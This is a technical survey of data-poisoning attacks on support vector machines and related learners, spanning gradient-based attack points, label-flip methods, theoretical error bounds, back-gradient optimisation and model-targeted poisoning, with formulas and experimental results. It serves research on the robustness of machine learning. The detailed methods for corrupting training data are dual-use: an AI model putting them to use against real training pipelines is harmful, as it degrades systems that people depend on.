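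Kloft and Laskov ran into a version of this difficulty in 2010. In their proofs, the attacker can choose any vector that the detector accepts in the transformed space. For their experiments on web traffic, they described each HTTP request by its three-byte sequences, which gives 256³, or almost 17 million, possible features. They chose a linear kernel over an RBF kernel because it let them calculate directly with these features, although it was slightly less accurate (0.987 against 0.989, where 1 is perfect detection).

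Most lists of features matched no real request, because overlapping byte sequences have to fit together. Finding the request that best approximates a given list is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The optimal attack is a weighted combination of training requests, so Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining copies of real requests end to end in roughly the right proportions. They then placed the result in the body of a type of request whose body servers should ignore. The resulting requests were very long, and the attack progressed at about half the theoretical speed for a simpler detector, which they attributed to the approximations.

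In 2012 Biggio and colleagues named one other predecessor that worked only in the transformed space, Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*. Kloft and Laskov's work is a closer precedent for poisoning, because Brückner and Scheffer studied a game in which the adversary alters the data that a linear model receives after training.

The gradient attack avoids the pre-image problem because it starts from an input and searches only among inputs. It cannot find harmful vectors that have no pre-image, but the attacker could not submit those anyway.

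### How far an attack point reaches

Under the linear kernel, the derivative x_i does not depend on x_c, so the gradient is constant as long as x_c remains an error support vector, no training point changes set, and the same validation points have a positive loss. The search then moves in a straight line, and the loss rises at a steady rate. Because the gradient does not shrink as x_c moves away from the data, the loss stops rising only when a change of set reverses the gradient, as in the three-point example of the previous section, or when x_c reaches the edge of the permitted box. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 or more gives a distant point even more influence, because the kernel's derivative grows with distance.

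The RBF derivative has length 2γd·exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between x_c and x_i. For γ = 0.5 this is d·exp(−d²/2):

| Distance d | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel gradient | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.001 |

The gradient is largest at d = 1 (in general, at 1/√(2γ)), and at a distance of 4 it is more than 400 times smaller. It points from x_c towards x_i. Among validation points with a positive loss, an attack point labelled −1 is therefore drawn towards the positive ones and pushed away from the negative ones, and only those within a distance of about 3 have much effect. This describes the direct part of the gradient, but the compensation by the margin support vectors fades with distance in the same way. A search with an RBF kernel explores the neighbourhood of its starting point, so a different start can lead to a different result.

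Under the 2012 paper's convention for γ, the gradient at distance 4 is 0.037, about 27 times larger. Both publications state γ = 0.5 for what appears to be the same experiment, so the kernel width that Biggio and colleagues used is uncertain.

A distant attack point can still do harm under an RBF kernel. Suppose there is a single feature, with one positive training example at 1, one negative example at −1, γ = 0.5 and C = 2. The clean SVM labels every input above 0 as positive. The attacker adds a point labelled −1, so far away in either direction that its kernel values with the other two points are practically zero. The clean score there is about 0, but a point labelled −1 must score −1 or less to satisfy the margin, so the new point violates it and receives weight. Under the linear kernel, by contrast, a point labelled −1 and placed at −10 would be a reserve point, with zero weight.

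Retraining gives the distant point a weight of 0.64 and lowers the offset b from 0 to −0.36. The bump around the positive example is high enough to overcome this offset only near that example.

| Position of the attack point | Inputs that the SVM labels positive |
|---|---|
| No attack point | all above 0 |
| Very far away, on either side | from −0.02 to 2.7 |
| At 2 | from 0.03 to 1.3 |

A positive example at 3 would thus fall victim to an attack point at 50 or at −50. But the damage is the same at both places and at every point around them, so the gradient there is practically zero and the search cannot find its way to 2, where the point would do more harm. Copying an example from the attacked class avoids such a start, since other examples of that class are usually close by. (One attack point for two clean ones is a poison fraction of 1/2, so the shift in b is far larger than a realistic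 attack could produce with one point.)

Statisticians had studied how much a single example can change a learned function before anyone attacked SVMs. They used the influence function, which measures how fast the learned function changes as a tiny share of the data moves to a given point. Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, gave conditions under which the influence function is bounded for several kernel classifiers, including SVMs. For regression, *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007) links a bounded influence function to a bounded kernel and a loss with bounded slope. The RBF kernel is bounded and the hinge loss has bounded slope, and both properties also matter when an attacker only flips labels.

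If the influence function is bounded, a vanishing share of the data cannot do unlimited damage. The damage can still be large, though, and one attack point among 50 or 100 training examples is more than a vanishing share. The linear kernel is also bounded when inputs must stay inside a box, so how much an attacker gains by moving a point farther away depends on the size of the box.

### The two-dimensional experiment

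Biggio and colleagues first tested the attack on artificial data with two features, where they could check the search against the whole loss surface. They drew 25 training points and 500 validation points per class from two round Gaussian clouds, centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. The clouds overlap so little that the best possible boundary, the vertical line halfway between them, would misclassify about 2.6% of points.

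The researchers started the search from a randomly chosen positive point, flipped its label to negative (the attacking class), and set C to 1 for both kernels. To draw the surface, they placed a negative attack point at positions throughout a square from −5 to 5 on each axis, trained an SVM for each position, and measured the hinge loss and classification error on the validation set. One attack point among 50 clean ones is a poison fraction of 2%.

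With the linear kernel, the attacker had to stay within a box from −4 to 4 on each axis. The search ended in one of the box's corners, so the result depended partly on the size of the box.

They set no such box for the RBF kernel. The search stopped by itself at a local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the position with the highest classification error in the square. They rightly call this overlap incidental, because the search was not designed to maximize the number of errors. Still, the maps of hinge loss and classification error looked much alike for both kernels, which supports using hinge loss as a stand-in for classification error.

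The RBF search had favourable conditions because the spread of the data suited the kernel width. Two points from the same cloud are typically about 1.5 apart, where the kernel gradient is still about three quarters of its maximum for γ = 0.5. A flipped positive point therefore starts close enough to many positive validation points for them to affect its gradient. The experiment shows only one path per kernel, so it does not show how often a search from another starting point would stall.

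### Handwritten digits

For a test on real data they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained SVMs to tell apart 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. They rescaled the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. They used a linear kernel with C = 1, 100 training images and 500 validation images, and measured the final error on the MNIST test images for the two digits. (They give the size of this test set as about 2,000 images per digit. MNIST has only 10,000 test images for all ten digits, so 2,000 per pair is more likely.)

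A single attack point, at a poison fraction of 1%, raised the test error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Each search started from an ordinary training image with the wrong label, so the error at the start measures the effect of the flipped label alone. The optimised image raised the error far more than the flipped label did.

The search also made each image look more like its false label. In the first pair, the attacker labelled a 7 as a 1, and the lower part of the 7 straightened as the search altered its pixels. The lower part of the 9 became rounder, like that of an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise around its outer edge that suggested a 0.

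Each of these results is the best of five restarts, which Biggio and colleagues did not report until 2014. An attacker can also restart and keep the best result, so this does not invalidate the results, but they show the effect of a good attack point rather than a typical one.

Both publications include a second experiment that gives a better idea of typical results. It added attack points one at a time, without restarts, and averaged the results over several random draws of the training and validation images. The error rose steadily with the number of attack points. To reach 15–20%, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data. That percentage is a share of the whole training set, including the attack points, so the poison fraction ε is slightly higher, at about 0.042 to 0.064. On average, it thus took four to six attack points to reach the error that a single point had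 caused in the selected runs.

Biggio and colleagues attribute the difference to the restarts. Another cause may be that the single-point results came from what they describe as exemplary runs, each on one draw of the data, while the second experiment averaged over good and bad draws. Results varied widely between draws, which they attribute to the small samples. They reported no comparison with random label flips for more than one attack point, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage from 4–6% contamination came from optimising the images.

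The validation error was generally higher than the test error. The paper attributes this to the smaller validation set, but a small sample alone makes an estimate noisier but doesn't systematically raise it. A likelier reason is that the search chose the attack point specifically to raise the error on those 500 images. The test error is therefore the fairer measure, and the headline figures are still striking by that measure.

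The small training set matters more for whether the result generalizes. A linear SVM on 784 pixels has 785 adjustable numbers, and here it was trained on only 100 images. With so many adjustable numbers, it can usually separate 101 images however they are labelled, and one mislabelled image can tilt the boundary in directions that the others hardly constrain. With thousands of training images, there are far fewer such directions, and one image is a much smaller share of the data. Later researchers found much less damage when they poisoned linear classifiers trained on the full set of images for a pair of digits.

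Neither publication tested poisoning with a non-linear kernel on real data. The introduction to the 2014 chapter mentions experiments with linear and non-linear kernels in realistic applications, but the chapter's RBF results on real data concern evasion, in which the attacker alters malicious PDF files to get them past a trained detector. For poisoning, the evidence on non-linear kernels came from the 50 training points in two dimensions. The derivation shows that the attack applies to an RBF kernel, but not how much it would damage an RBF classifier for digits, where distances between images are much larger and a badly chosen γ could make the gradient negligible.

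### What stands between the attack and a real system

Unlike the attack on SpamBayes, the gradient attack requires control over the label. A 7 with the label 1 gets into a training set only if the labeller makes a mistake or works for the attacker. Where people assign the labels, Biggio and colleagues suggest adding constraints to the search so that a labeller would give the finished example the intended label. This might be possible, since the search moved each digit image towards its false label even without these constraints. But they did not show the images to human labellers, and an image halfway between a 7 and a 1 could get either label.

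The attacker also needs the training data or a surrogate dataset, and neither publication tested a surrogate for poisoning. Results in the digit experiments varied widely between random draws of 100 images, so an attack point tuned to a surrogate of that size may do less harm to an SVM trained on a different draw.

An attacker must also turn the features back into a real object. Staying in the input space solves the pre-image problem for the kernel, but a point in that space is still a list of numbers. For digits this hardly matters, because a list of 784 brightness values is an image. A spam filter, however, may count words, discard rare ones and rescale the counts for message length. A gradient step could then add 0.3 occurrences of one word and remove 0.1 of another, and there may be no email that matches the result. Biggio and colleagues left this inverse problem open in 2012.

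In the evasion section of their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues suggest a way to keep the search from producing features that no working email or file has. At each step, the attacker edits the real email or file to bring its features as close as possible to the next point in the search. The attacker then always has a working object, as with Kloft and Laskov's joined HTTP requests, but the search no longer follows the gradient exactly. How much this reduces the damage depends on the features, and cannot be determined from the digit experiments.

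### How others judged the paper

The work began in 2011, when Biggio, Nelson and Laskov were together at the University of Tübingen. They asked whether manipulated data could also defeat the more complex methods in general use. Biggio later said they picked SVMs because the method was popular and had a sound theoretical basis.

In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave the paper its Test of Time award, which goes to a paper from the conference ten years earlier. AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) reports that the committee called it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning and credited it with starting the thorough investigation of the problem. The committee also noted that the method works with kernels, so it needs no explicit description of the transformed space. The University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov had become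 a professor, reported that the paper ranked first among the 244 presented at the 2012 conference. ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022) lists two honourable mentions from the same year, including Quoc Le and colleagues' work on learning high-level features from unlabelled data.

The committee cited the questions the paper opened and the research that followed, not the size of the effect on MNIST. The University of Liechtenstein counted more than 5,000 articles on the security of artificial intelligence published in the intervening decade.

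## Attacks that only change labels, from 2011

Some attackers cannot submit inputs but can influence the labels of examples the victim already holds. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) studied this case the year before they published the gradient attack. They showed that such an attacker can subvert SVM training and proposed a modified SVM as a defence.

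*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in 2015) describes several ways to tamper with training labels. If a spam filter learns from user feedback, an attacker can report messages wrongly with just an email account that the filter protects. An attacker can also give false answers to a system that asks users to check its decisions and learns from their responses, such as PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files. Administrators of websites that pay crowds of people to spread spam can falsify the data that researchers collect from those sites to train detectors.

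The experiments assume a stronger attacker than any of these. The attacker sees the whole training set, knows the learning algorithm, and can flip any L labels, all equally easy to flip. An email user can relabel only the messages that reach their own account, so a real attack of this kind would probably do less harm.

### A search over subsets

Let y be the original labels and z the labels after the attack. Xiao and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

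maximise over z: ½‖w_z‖² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i f_z(x_i))

where f_z, with weights w_z, is the SVM trained on the labels z, and z differs from y in at most L places

The sum runs over the training inputs with their original labels, so the attacker needs no separate validation set. The first term comes from the SVM's own training objective. It increases with the length of w, but a long w is not harmful in itself.

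Choosing the best labels to flip is a bilevel problem, like that of the gradient-based attack of 2012, but a label is either +1 or −1, so there is no gradient to follow. The problem is also NP-hard. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips out of 300 labels, which meant checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

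Choosing 20 of 200 labels to flip, one at a time, would take only 3,810 retrainings, but the effect of one flip can depend on the others. Suppose three positive training points have the same input, and the attacker flips one of them. Their combined hinge loss is then 2 max(0, 1 − f) + max(0, 1 + f), which is smallest at a score of f = 1, so it still favors classifying that input as positive. After a second flip, the loss is smallest at f = −1, so it favors a negative classification. A search that tested each flip separately would measure little effect from the first and might never try the second.

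### What learning theory says about wrong labels

Theorists had already studied how much error bad training data can force on any learning method. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li assumed that an adversary gains control of each training example with probability η and can then replace both its input and its label. They proved that, on some learning problems, this adversary can force a test error of at least η/(1 − η) on any learner. Since η is a share of the whole training set, η/(1 − η) is the ratio of attack points to clean points, which is the poison fraction ε. An attacker who adds 10 points for every 100 clean ones can therefore force an error of about 10% on such problems.

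In a simplified version of the proof, two possible target rules differ only on one input, x*, which makes up a share p of the clean data. The adversary adds copies of x* with the wrong label until there are as many wrong copies as correct ones, which takes a poison fraction of p. The training data then look the same whichever rule is true. Whichever label the learner picks for x*, it misclassifies a share p of all test inputs under one of the two rules.

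Label flipping leads to a different bound. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced an adversary who sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. The lowest error a learner can guarantee against this adversary is about 2η, and *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) notes that the figure is the same if the adversary can change only labels. The factor of 2 can be seen in the example of x*. Each flip removes a correct copy of x* and adds a wrong one, so flipping half the copies is enough to make the two rules indistinguishable. An adversary who can flip a share η of all labels can therefore do this for an x* with p = 2η.

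Random label errors are far less harmful than deliberate ones. Kearns and Li note that some learners can tolerate random flips at any rate below one half. With enough data, the correct label remains in the majority at every input.

Later papers sometimes confuse these results. Xiao and colleagues' 2015 article gives η/(1 − η) as the bound for random label noise and 2η as the bound for adversarial label noise. The second bound is correct, but the first is for Kearns and Li's adversary, who can also change inputs. The η/(1 − η) bound does not hold for randomised classifiers, although Kearns and Li remark that their results extend to them. A classifier that guesses at x* is wrong only half the time under either rule. Blanc proved that randomised classifiers can halve the guaranteed error in general, to ½ · η/(1 − η) against malicious noise and to η against adversarial label flips. An ordinary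 SVM is not randomised, so the original bounds apply to it.

Both bounds describe the worst-case learning problem, so they don't predict the damage on a particular dataset. If some rule in the learner's class is perfectly accurate, a learner with enough data can keep its error to at most about 2η by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels.

An SVM minimises the hinge loss instead, so the 2η guarantee does not cover it. If the clean SVM classifies a point correctly with a score of size 5, flipping its label adds one disagreement but increases the hinge loss by 6. A few flips far from the boundary can therefore have a disproportionate effect.

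### Four ways to choose the flips

The 2015 article compares four approximate methods. In the table, "training" means training one SVM.

| Attack | What it optimises | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| alfa | Low loss of the new SVM on the flipped labels, high loss of the clean SVM on them | One training and one linear program per round |
| alfa-cr | The attacker's objective, with labels that can take intermediate values | One training and one gradient per step, for at least L steps |
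| alfa-tilt | The angle between the old and new boundaries | One training per random set of flips |
| Correlated clusters | The number of errors on the original labels | About L trainings for each new set of flips |

The 2012 method, *alfa*, turns the bilevel problem into a single minimisation. The attacker looks for labels that have a high loss under the clean SVM but that a retrained SVM can fit well. Such an SVM tends to get the original labels wrong. The attacker lists every training point twice, once with each label. The flipped copy gets a weight q_i between 0 and 1, and the original copy gets 1 − q_i. The method then alternates between training an SVM on the weighted points and recalculating the weights for that SVM. At the end, the attacker flips the L labels with the largest q_i.

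In the first round, alfa sets all losses of the new SVM to zero, so the weights depend only on the clean SVM. It then flips the labels of the L points that the clean SVM classifies correctly with the greatest confidence. Later rounds replace flips that the retrained SVM cannot fit. In the 2012 experiments, the method usually converged in 5 to 10 rounds, and an attack on 300 training points took about 3 seconds.

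*alfa-cr* lets the labels vary continuously, which gives the attacker a gradient. It differentiates the KKT conditions as in the 2012 attack, but now a label z_ℓ changes instead of an input. The margin support vectors must compensate as follows:

Σ_{j∈S} z_j ∂α_j = −α_ℓ

z_i ∂b + Σ_{j∈S} Q_ij ∂α_j = −z_i K(x_i, x_ℓ) α_ℓ − [i = ℓ] f(x_ℓ), for each i in S

Here Q_ij = z_i z_j K(x_i, x_j), and [i = ℓ] is 1 when i = ℓ and 0 otherwise. The last term is needed because z_ℓ both helps determine f and appears in point ℓ's own margin condition.

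If point ℓ is a reserve point, both right-hand sides are zero, and so is its part of the gradient. The search must therefore begin with the labels of support vectors. It can change a reserve point's label only after other changes have turned that point into a support vector. At regular intervals, the method ranks the labels by how far they have moved and flips the top ones, one more each time, until it has flipped L labels.

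*alfa-tilt* is a revised version of the 2011 attack. It generates random sets of flips and keeps the one that rotates the boundary most, because the angle is related to the error if the data are spread uniformly. To build a set, it draws a random boundary and gives each point the value

v_i = α_i/C − 0.1 s_i − 0.1 r_i

where s_i and r_i measure how confidently the clean SVM and the random boundary classify the point correctly. It then flips the L points with the lowest values. Reserve points tend to come first because their α_i is zero, so alfa-tilt favours the very points that alfa-cr cannot start with. The random boundary coordinates the flips in the two classes so that they turn the SVM's boundary in the same direction.

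The published formula for alfa-tilt maximises the cosine of the angle between the old and new w. The cosine is largest when the boundary has not rotated, so the attacker should minimise it. The angle also ignores the offset b, so flips that shift the boundary without rotating it leave the angle unchanged.

*Correlated clusters* measures the damage directly by training an SVM on each candidate set of flips and counting its errors on the original labels. It starts from random single flips, adds further flips, and keeps a small population of the most damaging sets. When a set has more than L flips, it undoes one. This takes much more computation than the other methods, but it evaluates each new flip together with those already in the set.

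### Optimised flips against simple ones

Xiao and colleagues first tested the four attacks on two artificial datasets with two features. A straight line separates the classes in one dataset, and a parabola in the other. They flipped 20 of 200 training labels and measured the error on 800 test points, with C = 1 for both kernels and γ = 0.5 for the RBF kernel. On the parabolic data, the correlated clusters attack raised the error of the RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%.

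They also tried three simpler strategies: flipping the labels of the points nearest the boundary, the points farthest from it, or random points. For the random strategy they took the best of ten draws, which makes it stronger than ordinary labelling mistakes. The optimised attacks generally did more damage than all three. No attack was best throughout. For example, alfa-cr and alfa-tilt beat alfa on the linearly separable data but not on the parabolic data.

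The article then reports results on five public datasets (*dna*, *acoustic*, *ijcnn1*, *seismic* and *splice*), using 500 training examples from each and choosing C and γ by cross-validation. With 20% of labels flipped, the four attacks brought the error close to 50%, the level of random guessing on balanced classes. The three simple strategies barely raised it to 30%. Correlated clusters was often the most damaging attack, bringing the RBF SVM's error to almost 50% on *dna* and *seismic*. On *acoustic* and *ijcnn1*, alfa and alfa-tilt achieved similar results with far less computation.

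The 2012 paper includes a more detailed comparison with random flips. On ten datasets, Xiao and colleagues measured the percentage of training labels that an attacker must flip to reach a 50% error. These are five of the results for 300 training examples, averaged over 60 repetitions:

| Dataset | Linear, random | Linear, alfa | RBF, random | RBF, alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | 42.5% | 17.4% | 22.6% | 7.8% |
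| covtype | 36.9% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 3.9% |
| dna | 43.5% | 43.2% | 46.7% | 19.2% |
| letter | 41.5% | 19.1% | 35.3% | 11.9% |
| satimage | 46.4% | 22.3% | 43.4% | 23.3% |

Across all ten datasets, random flipping needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as many flips as alfa against the RBF SVM, and 1.0 to 2.4 times as many against the linear SVM. According to the paper's text, alfa needed the fewest flips under both kernels, but the paper's figures support this only for the RBF kernel. Against the linear SVM with 300 training examples, flipping the farthest points needed fewer flips than alfa on four datasets and the same number on one other. An attacker who knows roughly which examples are easiest to classify can thus do much of the damage alfa does to a linear SVM without optimisation.

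The required percentage of flipped labels was roughly the same for 100 and 300 training examples under the linear kernel, but it grew under the RBF kernel. On *seismic*, for example, alfa had to flip 4.3% of 100 labels but 9.6% of 300. The lowest figures are therefore a poor guide to larger training sets. Some are also low because the classifier was inaccurate even without flipped labels. On *covtype* with 100 examples, two or three random flips were enough to bring the RBF SVM to a 50% error, so it must have been close to guessing before the attack.

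### Why a bounded kernel does not help

Christmann and Steinwart used robust statistics to show that an SVM with a bounded kernel, such as the RBF, has a bounded influence function under certain conditions, which limits the damage from a very small share of bad data. They also obtained some results on the maxbias, the largest change that a given share of bad data can cause. Because of such results, researchers had recommended bounded kernels to make SVMs more robust to changes in the training data.

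In the label-flip experiments, the RBF kernel gave no such advantage. In 2012, with 300 training examples, alfa needed fewer flips against the RBF SVM than against the linear one on nine of the ten datasets. In 2015, with C and γ chosen by cross-validation, the attacks had similar effects on both kernels. Xiao and colleagues write that their results on artificial data "somehow" contradict the earlier theory, but they also explain that the theory doesn't apply because it concerns arbitrary changes to the inputs, and label flips leave the inputs unchanged.

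In an SVM without the offset b, flipping L labels can change the score of any input by at most 2CLB, where B is the largest value of K(x, x) over the inputs. This bound holds because the term ½‖w‖² penalises large changes in w. Under the linear kernel, B is the largest squared length of an input, so an attacker who can submit inputs can raise it by submitting a point very far from the origin. They cannot do this under the RBF kernel, where B is always 1. But an attacker who only flips labels cannot change B under either kernel, so a bounded kernel does not remove any attack available to them.

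A bound can also be too loose to be useful. With C = 1 and 20 flips, the RBF bound on the change in score is 40, but a change of 2 is enough to move a point from one edge of the margin to the other.

The RBF kernel may even help the attacker. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a curved boundary is easier to distort with a few well-chosen label flips. Flipping the labels of neighbouring points can cause errors in the region around them, while a linear boundary has to fit the whole dataset at once. The 2012 paper gives a related explanation: the training points lie further apart in the RBF kernel's transformed space, so each label has more influence on the boundary.

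### Random flips on larger training sets

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested how random label flips affect linear SVMs with larger training sets. They used 8,000 training images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Both tasks have ten classes. They gave randomly chosen training images random wrong labels and measured accuracy on 2,000 clean test images.

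| Labels flipped | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.00% | 76.65% |
| 5% | 81.25% | 71.50% |
| 10% | 80.45% | 70.05% |
| 20% | 79.05% | 70.65% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on MNIST and 6 on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was slightly higher with 20% flipped than with 10%, but the difference is small enough that it could be chance in a test of this size. Khan and Abusaqer used only one random seed, so the table does not show how much the results vary between draws. Their SVM was also weak when trained on clean labels. Logistic regression, another linear method, reached 90.05% accuracy on the same MNIST images, so a better-tuned SVM might respond differently to the flips.

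Random flips are especially mild with ten classes, because the wrong labels are spread over nine alternatives. If 20% of the images of the digit 7 get random wrong labels, 80% are still labeled 7, and each of the other labels appears on only about 2%. An attacker could instead give all the wrong labels to one class, or concentrate them on similar images.

In the two-class experiments of 2015, optimised attacks that flipped 20% of the labels raised the error to close to 50%, but those SVMs had only 500 training examples. Khan and Abusaqer did not try optimised flips, so their measurements describe careless labelling better than a deliberate attack, and it remains unclear how much of that damage would persist with 8,000 examples.

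## Cheaper attacks and less informed attackers, 2015 to 2026

The 2012 attack requires the victim's training data, the victim's value of C, and a new training run after every small step. Later researchers looked for ways to do without each of these. They began by writing the attack in a form that also covers other learning methods and shows what takes up the computing time.

### One gradient for many learning methods

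Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treated poisoning as a bilevel problem for a broad family of learners, and demonstrated attacks on SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. Let θ stand for all the numbers that a learner adjusts, J for its training objective, and L for the loss on the attacker's validation set. For one attack point, the problem is

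maximise over x_c: L(θ)

where θ minimises J on the clean data plus (x_c, y_c)

The gradient follows from the implicit function theorem, which describes how the solution of an equation moves when something else in the equation changes. If J is smooth, its slope with respect to every entry of θ is zero after training. A small move of x_c disturbs those slopes, and θ must shift until they are zero again. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to θ, known as the Hessian, and let B record how the slopes of J change as x_c moves. Then

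H ∂θ + B = 0, so ∂θ = −H⁻¹ B

and the chain rule gives the attacker's gradient:

∂L = −Bᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

where ∇L is the slope of L with respect to θ. If x_c also enters L directly, that direct effect is a further term.

The centroid detector that Kloft and Laskov attacked is the simplest example. Its θ is the mean of n + 1 points, which minimises J = ½ Σ_i ‖θ − x_i‖². Here H is n + 1 times the identity and B is minus the identity, so moving x_c by one unit moves the mean by 1/(n + 1).

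For an SVM, the parameters that change with x_c are the offset b and the weights of the margin support vectors. The bordered kernel matrix from the 2012 attack replaces H, and the kernel derivatives multiplied by α_c replace B. The direct term comes from K(x_k, x_c), which appears in the validation scores. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives its SVM formula from the dual problem in this way, as a special case.

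Starting from the dual is essential because, in the primal problem, margin support vectors lie exactly at the corner of the hinge loss, where it has no second derivative. Everywhere else its second derivative is zero. Ignoring the corners would leave only the identity matrix from ½‖w‖² as the objective's second derivative, and would miss how the margin support vectors compensate for the attack point. In the three-point example used earlier to derive the 2012 attack, this shortcut gives a gradient of (0.5, 1) instead of the correct (0, 1).

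### Attacks without the full matrix

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian H has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) considered this prohibitive for many practical purposes in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. A linear classifier for 784-pixel images has a Hessian of about 600,000 entries, which is manageable. They also attacked a small neural network with more than 450,000 parameters, whose Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and take up 1.6 terabytes at eight bytes each.

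An attacker can avoid storing H. The rearrangement described earlier for the SVM works here too: solve H v = ∇L once, and the gradient is −Bᵀ v. The conjugate gradient method solves such a system using only products of H with a vector, and two ordinary gradients are enough to approximate each product:

H z ≈ (∇J(θ + hz) − ∇J(θ)) / h, for a small number h

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) used Hessian-vector products to apply influence functions to modern models. Statisticians had used these functions to study robustness, but Koh and Liang wanted to find the training examples most responsible for a given prediction. Raising the weight of one training example by a small amount δ changes θ by about −δ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the slope of that example's loss. The slope of the loss on a test example then converts this change into an effect on the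 prediction. An attacker can also calculate how this effect varies with the training example's features, which leads back to −Bᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L.

Koh and Liang used influence functions to alter training images in ways that people could not see. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, the model Koh and Liang attacked was a logistic classifier that took its features from the second-to-last layer of a neural network, with the rest of the network held fixed. Koh and Liang also found that influence functions remained informative for models with non-differentiable losses, where the theory no longer holds. That is encouraging for the hinge loss, but ranking training examples usefully requires less precision than following a gradient for hundreds of steps.

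All of these methods assume that training has reached the exact optimum, since otherwise the slopes of J are not zero. Neural networks seldom get there. Back-gradient optimisation, which Muñoz-González and colleagues adapted from work on tuning model settings, replaces the optimum with the result of T steps of gradient descent:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇J(θ_t), where η is the step size

Each step is an explicit formula, so the chain rule can work backwards through all T steps, adding up the effect of x_c on each. This normally requires storing every intermediate θ. Back-gradient optimisation saves that memory by running training in reverse, recovering θ_{t−1} by adding back the step that led to θ_t. The published algorithm evaluates the gradient at θ_t instead of the unknown θ_{t−1}, so it recovers θ_{t−1} only approximately. If J = ½θ² and η = 0.1, for example, the recovered value is 1% too small.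 The amount of computation grows in proportion to T, and 60 to 200 steps were enough in the experiments.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on 100 training emails from Spambase, a dataset that records which of 54 words each email contains. An attacker who controlled 15% of the training data (ε of about 0.18) raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. Adding ten attack points among 1,000 training digits raised the larger network's error only slightly, but raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%.

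None of these experiments involved an SVM. Back-gradient optimisation needs smooth training steps, and the hinge loss is not smooth at its corner. An SVM attacker also has less need of it, because the linear system in the SVM attack has only one unknown per margin support vector, plus one, regardless of the number of features. These methods mainly extended poisoning to other models. For SVMs, retraining still took more computation than solving the linear system.

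### Choosing the bad classifier first

A gradient search can stop at a poor local maximum however cheaply it computes each step. Another approach splits the attack into two parts: the attacker first picks a classifier that does the desired harm, then looks for training points that lead the victim to it. Mei and Zhu had already used such a target classifier, but they still searched for the points by gradient. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, replaced that search with a simple loop:

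1. Train a model on the clean data plus the attack points found so far.
2. Among all permitted inputs and both labels, find the point whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target by the most.
3. Add that point and return to step 1.

The target model fits the chosen point much better than the current model does, so training on that point pulls the model towards the target. In the example from the start of this reference, four clean points lie on a line (positive at 1 and 3, negative at −1 and −3, with C = 1), and clean training gives f(x) = x. Suppose the attacker wants f(x) = 0.5x − 0.5, which moves the boundary from 0 to 1, and can use inputs between −3 and 3. The largest difference in loss is at x = 3 with the label −1, where the loss is 4 under the clean model and 2 under the target. Adding this one point and retraining gives exactly the target.

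Usually the loop approaches the target gradually. Suya and colleagues measure the remaining distance by the largest amount by which the model's loss exceeds the target's on any permitted point. They prove that after T attack points this distance is at most

(r_T + L_target − L_clean) / (γT)

L_target and L_clean are the losses of the target and the clean model on the clean data, and γ is a constant that depends on the target and the task. The term r_T is the regret, a standard measure of how much a learner loses by updating as data arrive instead of knowing all the data in advance. For a convex loss with suitable regularisation, it grows only like log T, so the distance shrinks towards zero as T grows. The guarantee holds for any target that can result from training on some dataset. It is stronger for targets that fit the clean data fairly well, because their L_target is small.

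A second theorem gives the minimum number of attack points for a given target, and its proof is short. If the victim ends up at the target, then no other model can have a lower objective on the poisoned data. Any model that beats the target on the clean data must therefore lose that advantage on the attack points, and each point can contribute only so much. In the notation used here for the SVM, with J the objective on the clean data alone, this means that for every other model θ

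number of attack points ≥ (J(target) − J(θ)) / (C × largest difference in loss)

where the difference is the loss of θ minus the loss of the target on a permitted point. (The published formula has extra terms because Suya and colleagues average the loss over the data, which makes the regularisation term heavier as points are added.) In the example on the line, the clean model gives (1.125 − 0.5)/2, or about 0.31, so the attacker needs at least one point. The loop used one.

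Suya and colleagues computed this bound for linear SVMs on two image tasks, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart (13,007 training images) and telling dogs from fish. The dog and fish data, called Dogfish, has 1,800 pictures, each described by 2,048 features from a neural network. The clean SVMs had test accuracies of 98.9% on the digits and 98.5% on Dogfish.

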